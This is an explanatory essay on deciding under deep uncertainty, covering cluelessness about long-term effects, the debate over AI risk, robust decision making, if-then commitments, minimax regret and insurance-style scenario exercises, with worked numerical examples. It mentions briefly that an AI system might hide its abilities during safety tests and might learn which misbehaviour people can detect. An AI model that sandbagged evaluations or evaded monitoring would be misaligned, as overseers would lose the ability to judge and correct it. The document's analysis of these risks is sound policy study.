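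Lewis also thinks that people can trust their guesses about which acts are better, because forecasters do better than chance on hard political questions. DiGiovanni doubts that success at forecasting near-term politics is much evidence that people can judge effects on the whole future. Even if it were, a donor would need to know how large her mistakes are as well as how often she is right. If she is right 51 per cent of the time, and gains 1 unit when she is right but loses 2 when she is wrong, she loses 0.47 units on average.

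### Leaving out what nobody can assess

A donor might instead compare acts only on the consequences she can assess. Philosophers call this bracketing. It would usually favour projects with near-term benefits. If she were choosing between funding bednets and granting wishes, she would ignore the distant effects of both and choose bednets because they save lives.

DiGiovanni objects that the result can depend on how people group the consequences. Suppose a water scheme will save 10 lives by supplying clean water. It will also divert a river, which will change the number of flood deaths in three provinces. Let *u* be the number of lives the diversion saves in the north, which could be anything from −100 to +100. It saves −*u* − 15 lives in the south, which does worse whenever the north does better, and *u* + 30 in the east.

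The donor can't tell whether any one province will gain or lose lives because of the river. But if she combines the north and the south, *u* cancels and she knows that they will lose 15 lives in total. If she combines the south and the east, she knows that they will gain 15.

| What she counts | What she ignores | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Clean water | All three provinces | 10 |
| Clean water, north and south together | East | −5 |
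| Clean water, south and east together | North | 25 |

She can't decide by adding up all three provinces, because the total, *u* + 15, could be positive or negative. She needs a reason to prefer one grouping, and the aim of doing the most good doesn't give her one. Bracketing is easier to defend if a donor has a different aim, such as helping the people her project is meant to serve.

### Would a long future be good?

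Preventing human extinction saves the people alive now and makes a long future possible. Kruus's term for not knowing whether that future would be good on balance is "axiological cluelessness" (axiology is the study of value). Life expectancy has risen and people have come to care about a wider range of others, which gives some reason for optimism. But humanity might also cause terrible suffering, for example to animals or digital minds.

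Kruus doubts that anyone can predict how long the favourable trends will last. The political and economic experts Tetlock studied did little better than chance at forecasting five years ahead, while longtermists assume that people's lives will be good on average for 100 million to 10 billion years.

In the strong form of axiological cluelessness, people know nothing about the value of the distant future. Kruus argues that they should then consider good and bad futures equally likely, so the distant future has an expected value of zero. Preventing extinction would then be valuable only because it would benefit people already alive.

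To show what follows, he uses a proposal that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie analysed. The proposal is to spend $250 billion on health systems around the world, which they assumed would reduce the risk of an existential biological catastrophe this century by 1 per cent of its present level. The cost of saving one year of life is:

Cost per life-year = *C* ÷ (*N* × *L* × *R*)

Here *C* is the total cost, *N* the expected number of catastrophes in the century, *L* the years of life lost in each, and *R* the proportional reduction in risk. With 10¹⁶ life-years at stake, the six estimates range from $0.125 to $1,600 per life-year. Five are below $100, which is roughly what GiveWell's top charities spend to save a year of life.

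If only the eight billion people alive today count, and each would lose 50 years, *L* falls to 4 × 10¹¹. Kruus reports a lowest cost of about $32 per life-year, but his formula gives a figure about a hundred times higher:

$250 billion ÷ (0.02 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 0.01) = $3,125

The correction strengthens his conclusion, because the programme now does worse than the charities on every estimate. But other work against extinction could still do better than them. On the most favourable estimate, a programme would do so if it achieved the same reduction for less than $8 billion.

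In the weak form, people know a little about the distant future. Kruus models possible futures that range from one in which every life is good to one in which every life is bad. Let *p* be the probability that good lives outnumber bad ones. If the probability is spread evenly within each half of the range, then:

Expected net life-years = *L* × (*p* − ½)

In Kruus's model, *p* must be about 81 per cent for the health programme to do better than GiveWell's charities on four of the six estimates, not 50.1 per cent as he says. About 50.13 per cent is enough only on the most favourable estimate, so a donor who thinks biological catastrophes are less likely than that estimate implies has to be much more confident that the future will be good.

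The strong form has a different weakness. Kruus justifies equal probabilities by saying that every possible utopia has an equally plausible dystopia, but the reasons for optimism and pessimism are not symmetrical. People usually try to improve their own lives and rarely seek suffering for its own sake, while factory farming shows that they can cause a great deal of it as a side effect. By Greaves's definition, this is complex cluelessness, and a range for *p* would represent it better than exactly one half.

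A range of values for *p* weakens the case for preventing extinction more than Kruus's expected value of zero for the distant future does. With a value of zero, the donor can still count the 4 × 10¹¹ life-years of people alive today. If *p* could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, the distant future is worth between −10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁵ life-years. Both figures are thousands of times larger in magnitude than the benefit to people alive today, so she can't tell whether preventing extinction does good overall.

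The value of some work on existential risk doesn't depend on whether survival is good. Kruus cites Greaves and MacAskill's example of an advanced AI that fixes the character of civilization for a very long time. If civilization will continue in any case, making it better is worthwhile even if civilization would still be bad on balance. The donor then has to know which changes would be lasting improvements, and Kruus thinks these may be harder to achieve than improvements in people's lives today.

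## How should people decide when no probability is trusted?

A donor who can't tell whether preventing extinction would do good can support something else. A government can't avoid the decision this way when companies are building more capable AI, because leaving them alone is also a policy. Writers disagree about whether deep uncertainty about AI is a reason to go ahead or to be cautious.

### Does ignorance favour going ahead?

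In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues for going ahead with AI. He points out that nobody foresaw the effects of printing or fossil fuels. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and he would still choose to have it. He expects the effects of AI to be just as hard to predict, so he recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is fairly unlikely. He also suspects that people talk themselves into pessimism because destruction is easier to describe than a changed society that holds together.

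Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because people will face radical uncertainty with or without AI. For most of their lives, Americans have lived in a dominant country and seen no radical technological change. He thinks the technological stability is ending and the dominance may be too. AI at least brings benefits, including help against other existential risks. He fears that waiting would let China take the lead, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation. He also supports AI safety research and has funded some of it. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he says that people worried about AI are too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state to reduce a risk that is far from certain.

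Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody can predict how a situation will turn out, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would have any idea what it was going to do, but that would hardly be a reason to stop worrying.

Alexander considers three arguments Cowen might be making and objects to each. The first is that no past invention has killed humanity. But the answer again depends on the reference class, since a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its probability is 1 per cent. By that reasoning, people could lower the probability that the alien starship is dangerous just by imagining more things it might do. The third is that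 people should ignore a danger until someone proves it. In reply, Alexander recalls doctors saying there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus could spread between people when nobody had yet studied the question. He puts his own probability of extinction from AI at 33 per cent, and complains that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 1 per cent or 33.

Alexander is right that Cowen cannot conclude that a risk is "distant" because AI's effects are "unpredictable". If people can't foresee those effects, they can't foresee that the effects will be harmless. A comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* adds that some dangers are easier to foresee than a technology's long-term effects. Engineers can tell in advance that a particular design of nuclear power station might melt down, even if they can't predict how nuclear power will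 affect society.

However, Alexander does not answer Cowen's claim that the old stability is ending anyway. Cowen's argument compares two dangerous futures, so it doesn't require AI to be safe. Suppose the risk of extinction this century would be 2 per cent without advanced AI, and that AI would halve this risk but add one of its own. Building AI would then lower the total risk only if the added risk was below about 1 per cent. Someone who is radically uncertain about both risks can't say whether it would. Cowen also treats the choice as one between going ahead and stopping, but companies can build AI at different speeds and with different safeguards.

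Irreversibility looks like a better basis for a default, since people can resume a postponed technology but can't undo extinction. But deaths during a delay are irreversible too. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine. A five-year delay would then lead to five million deaths, the same expected toll as a 1 in 1,600 chance of killing eight billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 1,600. People can't settle whether it would by pointing to their ignorance about AI. Still, a government that knows the threshold only has to judge whether the reduction exceeds it, which may be possible without a precise estimate.

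### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Robust decision making uses this advantage more systematically. It grew out of the work at RAND on plans that perform tolerably well in many futures. Analysts start from the available policies and look for the conditions under which each would fail, without first predicting which conditions will occur.

Suppose a government is planning how to feed its people if a huge volcanic eruption dims the sun. Its analysts list possible policies and agree on what counts as failure. One policy is to store half a year's harvest, and it fails if the store runs out.

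They then simulate the policy in many possible futures. A serious model would include trade, prices and transport. In a very simple one, the country loses a fraction *f* of its harvest in each of *n* years, so the total shortage, measured in normal harvests, is:

Shortage = *f* × *n*

The analysts try thousands of combinations of *f* and *n* without saying how likely any of them is, then look for what the failures have in common. In this model the store runs out whenever *f* × *n* is above 0.5, for example if the country loses more than 25 per cent of its harvest for two years, or more than 10 per cent for five.

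The analysts use this to revise the policy. If farmers normally feed a fifth of the harvest to animals, the government could plan to divert that grain to people. The shortage is then (*f* − 0.2) × *n*, and the store lasts unless losses exceed 45 per cent for two years or 30 per cent for five. The analysts simulate the new version, look for the remaining failures and revise it again. They might notice that both versions assume lorries will still have fuel. They stop when the next improvement would cost more than the government is willing to pay.

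The share of simulations in which a policy fails depends on the range of losses the analysts choose, so it is not the probability that the policy will fail. If they spread two-year losses evenly between 0 and 50 per cent, the original policy fails in half of the runs. If they spread them between 0 and 100 per cent, it fails in three quarters, although the volcanic risk is the same. To choose where the range ends, the analysts must judge which losses are plausible. The government must also judge whether losses above 45 per cent are likely enough to justify a larger store. But it now needs probabilities only for losses that would change its decision.

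### Plans with triggers

A government can also postpone part of the decision. Under an adaptive plan, it takes modest measures now, chooses warning signs to monitor, sets a threshold for each, and prepares its response in advance. Karnofsky has proposed "if-then commitments" of this kind for AI, under which a developer would shut down a model that showed a specified dangerous ability.

The thresholds have to allow for the time the response takes. Suppose some ability of AI systems doubles every four months and the necessary safeguards take a year to build. The ability will double three times in that year, so work on the safeguards must begin when the ability is at one eighth of the dangerous level. If testers need another four months to notice that AI has crossed the threshold, the threshold must be set at one sixteenth of the dangerous level.

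Such a plan doesn't require a probability that AI is dangerous, but it assumes that clear warning signs will probably come before a catastrophe. It would fail if a system hid its abilities during tests, or if a company facing strong competition raised the threshold after reaching it.

### Three policies compared

Different decision rules can lead to different choices. In this invented example, a government can adopt light safeguards, heavy restrictions, or adaptive safeguards that start light and tighten when tests reveal danger. The losses in the table include both the harm from AI and the benefits people give up.

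| Policy | Loss if danger is low | Loss if danger is high | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light safeguards | 1 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Adaptive safeguards | 3 | 35 | 35 | 10 |
| Heavy restrictions | 25 | 25 | 25 | 24 |

A government that follows the maxmin rule chooses heavy restrictions because their worst possible loss is the smallest. Compared with adaptive safeguards, heavy restrictions reduce the loss by 10 units if the danger is high and increase it by 22 units if the danger is low.

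The last column is for a government that follows another rule, minimax regret. Regret measures how much worse a policy turns out than the best one available would have been:

Regret = loss from the policy − lowest loss from any listed policy in the same conditions

If the danger is low, light safeguards are best, so heavy restrictions have a regret of 25 − 1 = 24. If the danger is high, heavy restrictions are best, and light safeguards have a regret of 100 − 25 = 75. The government picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is adaptive safeguards.

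It can also compare expected losses without settling on a probability. If *p* is the probability that the danger is high, the expected losses are:

Light safeguards: 1 + 99*p*

Adaptive safeguards: 3 + 32*p*

Heavy restrictions: 25

Adaptive safeguards have a lower expected loss than light ones if *p* is above 2/67, or about 3 per cent, and a lower expected loss than heavy restrictions if *p* is below 22/32, or about 69 per cent. An adviser who puts *p* at 5 per cent and one who puts it at 60 per cent should therefore both recommend adaptive safeguards. Even if neither can justify her figure, they don't need to resolve their disagreement if both are confident that *p* is between 3 and 69 per cent.

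The answer is only as reliable as the losses in the table, and some of these depend on probabilities that the table doesn't show. The loss of 35 under adaptive safeguards depends on how often the warning signs work. Suppose the loss is 25 when they work, as under heavy restrictions, and 100 when they don't, as under light safeguards. An average of 35 then implies that they work about 87 per cent of the time. If they worked only half the time, the average would be 62.5 and the greatest regret would rise to 37.5. A government that minimizes regret would then switch to heavy restrictions. Adaptive safeguards would still have the lowest expected loss, but only for probabilities between about 5 and 37 per cent.

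Adding a policy that the government doesn't adopt can also change its choice. Suppose it could join an international halt to AI development, with a loss of 40 if the danger is low and 5 if it is high. The second loss is small because a dangerous technology would have brought few benefits. If the danger is high, the regret from every other policy is now measured against the halt's loss of 5. The greatest regret from adaptive safeguards rises from 10 to 30, while for heavy restrictions it stays at 24 and for the halt it is 39. A government that minimizes its greatest regret would therefore switch from adaptive safeguards to heavy restrictions.

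When the halt is an option, heavy restrictions don't minimise expected loss at any probability. Adaptive safeguards are best for probabilities between 3 and about 55 per cent, and the halt is best above that. The maxmin rule also recommends heavy restrictions here, so a government can't avoid this poor choice by checking that both rules agree.

Adding another possible future can have the opposite effect. Cowen worries that restrictions would let a less careful country take the lead. Suppose that in this future heavy restrictions lead to a loss of 90, light ones 50 and adaptive safeguards 40. With the original three policies, the worst loss from heavy restrictions is now 90, so adaptive safeguards become the best choice under the maxmin rule. Someone has to decide whether this future is plausible enough to include, and leaving it out in effect gives it a probability of zero.

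### Regulating without probabilities

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once headed the White House office that reviews federal regulations, has examined when regulators should try to eliminate the worst case (Sunstein 2024, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*). He accepts that people's choices imply probabilities but denies that this rules out Knightian uncertainty. His two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers also imply probabilities, but nobody would treat those as well-founded estimates.

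Sunstein distinguishes pure uncertainty from bounded uncertainty, in which regulators know the limits of a range but nothing about the probabilities within it. Regulators can sometimes still make a decision under bounded uncertainty. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and will bring benefits of $150 million to $5 billion, they should adopt it. This break-even test doesn't help if the costs and the benefits of a technology could each be anything from zero to $900 billion.

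For those cases he considers the maxmin rule, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought the rule most suitable when people can't assign probabilities, care little about gaining more than the rule guarantees them, and could face outcomes they can hardly accept if they chose another option. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, a person must choose between an option that will bring her either $100 or a bullet and one that will bring either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any probabilities, she has good reason to choose the second.

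Few real choices are so easy. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst case from AI could mean giving up enormous gains in health and wealth, and that precautions can create uncertain risks of their own. A society that faces many possible catastrophes might also spend everything on the first and leave nothing for lesser disasters that are 90 per cent likely. But he rejects the common objection that the rule makes sense only for people with an infinite aversion to risk, because that objection assumes they know the probabilities.

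Sunstein advises asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternative, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose that, compared with a ban, allowing a new technology could bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. Under maxmin, regulators would ban the technology, but Sunstein thinks they could reasonably allow it. He presents this as a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. If these are the only two outcomes, however, allowing the technology is better in expectation only if the chance of the gain is above about 1 in 200. His conclusion is attractive because most technologies would seem to pass so low a threshold, but that is a judgment about likelihood.

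Judgments of this kind also determine when the maxmin rule applies. Gardiner would use it only for realistic threats. In his earlier article *Maximin*, Sunstein finds the rule attractive when, for example, the worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable. Earlier writers used the rule to argue against genetically modified crops and nuclear power, and Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe is possible and waiting for more information would be imprudent. Regulators who follow his rule still have to decide which catastrophes are genuine.

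### Stories for insurers

Sunstein assumes that regulators can list the possible outcomes. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think listing them is the main difficulty with advanced AI, because analysts haven't yet imagined many of the harms it could cause. They propose that some people write detailed stories about catastrophes and insurance specialists then estimate how likely and how costly each would be.

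A US programme already does part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. The description included the street corner, time of day and wind direction. Insurers could use these details to work out which properties and workers they covered, even though nothing like it had ever happened.

Under the proposal, an agency would write a similar story about AI and send it to the insurance specialists. For each story, they would estimate how often such an event should occur (λ) and the average loss when it does (ξ). The agency would add the results to estimates for catastrophes that have already happened, publish the new total and begin another story. The expected annual loss from each kind of event is:

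Expected annual loss = λ × ξ

For example, an event that occurs once in 200 years and costs $100 billion has an expected loss of $500 million a year. Without the exercise, an analyst who has a 20 per cent chance of thinking of the event will leave out an average of $400 million of that annual loss.

Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the insurance specialists to work separately, because a writer may become anxious about her own story. A specialist who did not help write it can more easily conclude that its events are almost impossible. The exercise could therefore reduce exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers.

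Biased speculation can give a worse picture of the risk than no speculation, even when it produces new scenarios, although the paper claims otherwise. If the specialists thought the event in the example would occur once in 20 years, they would estimate the annual loss at $5 billion, which is $4.5 billion too high. An analyst who had never heard of the event would estimate no loss from it and be only $500 million too low. The paper's formula for the error of people who don't speculate can't reveal this problem, because it measures their error against the speculators' estimate. Knight's question about what a probability is based on therefore still has to be answered for each new scenario.

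A bomb on a particular corner on a particular morning is extremely unlikely, but there are many scenarios like it. Suppose there are 10,000, no two of which can happen together, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of happening in a given year. The chance that one of them will happen that year is 1 in 1,000. Specialists who estimate the probability of only one scenario will understate the danger, and they can correct for this only by judging how many similar scenarios there are.

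The method also leaves out scenarios nobody has imagined, which the paper describes as known to God alone. The paper warns that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about the ones they haven't imagined. Publishing the stories could also help terrorists, or AI systems that learn which kinds of misbehaviour people are prepared to detect.

The stories may be more useful than the estimates. In another of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a chemical weapon and then needs a laboratory to make it. Readers can see where someone could have stopped him, for instance by monitoring suspicious requests to the system or access to laboratories. They can do this without knowing how likely the attack is, much as the analysts in the food example found where the store would run out. They need at least a rough idea of likelihood only when choosing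 which attacks to prevent first.

### Resilience and scenarios without weights

Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of existential risk from AI too unreliable for policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend basing policy on resilience instead. This means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its exact source, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few organizations, partly because a failure or abuse of power at one of them could then do more damage.

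Some of these measures are worthwhile without any estimate of the danger from AI. If better software security costs 10 units and prevents 12 units of harm from ordinary crime, a government should pay for it even if AI turns out to be harmless. If it prevents only 6 units, the government must also expect it to prevent at least 4 units of harm from AI, so the decision again depends on how probable that harm is.

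Resilience depends on people surviving the first serious failure and having time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is likely because they expect AI to spread slowly and people to keep control of it. Someone who thinks a single system could defeat all defences at once will rely less on recovery and more on prevention. Both would find better protection against pandemics useful, but they would disagree about restricting access to powerful models, because Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions create fragility and the other side thinks they are a necessary safeguard.

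The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate sharply. It gives no probabilities for these outcomes, which does not mean that each has a one in three chance. But by calling all three plausible, the experts have judged that none is too unlikely to plan for.

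Governments can use such a range to test their policies. Suppose officials plan to review their safety rules every three years. This may be enough if progress slows. But if the abilities of AI systems double every four months, they will double nine times between reviews, a 512-fold increase. With annual reviews, the increase between reviews would be eightfold. Annual reviews would also cost more, so a government must decide whether rapid progress is likely enough to justify the expense.
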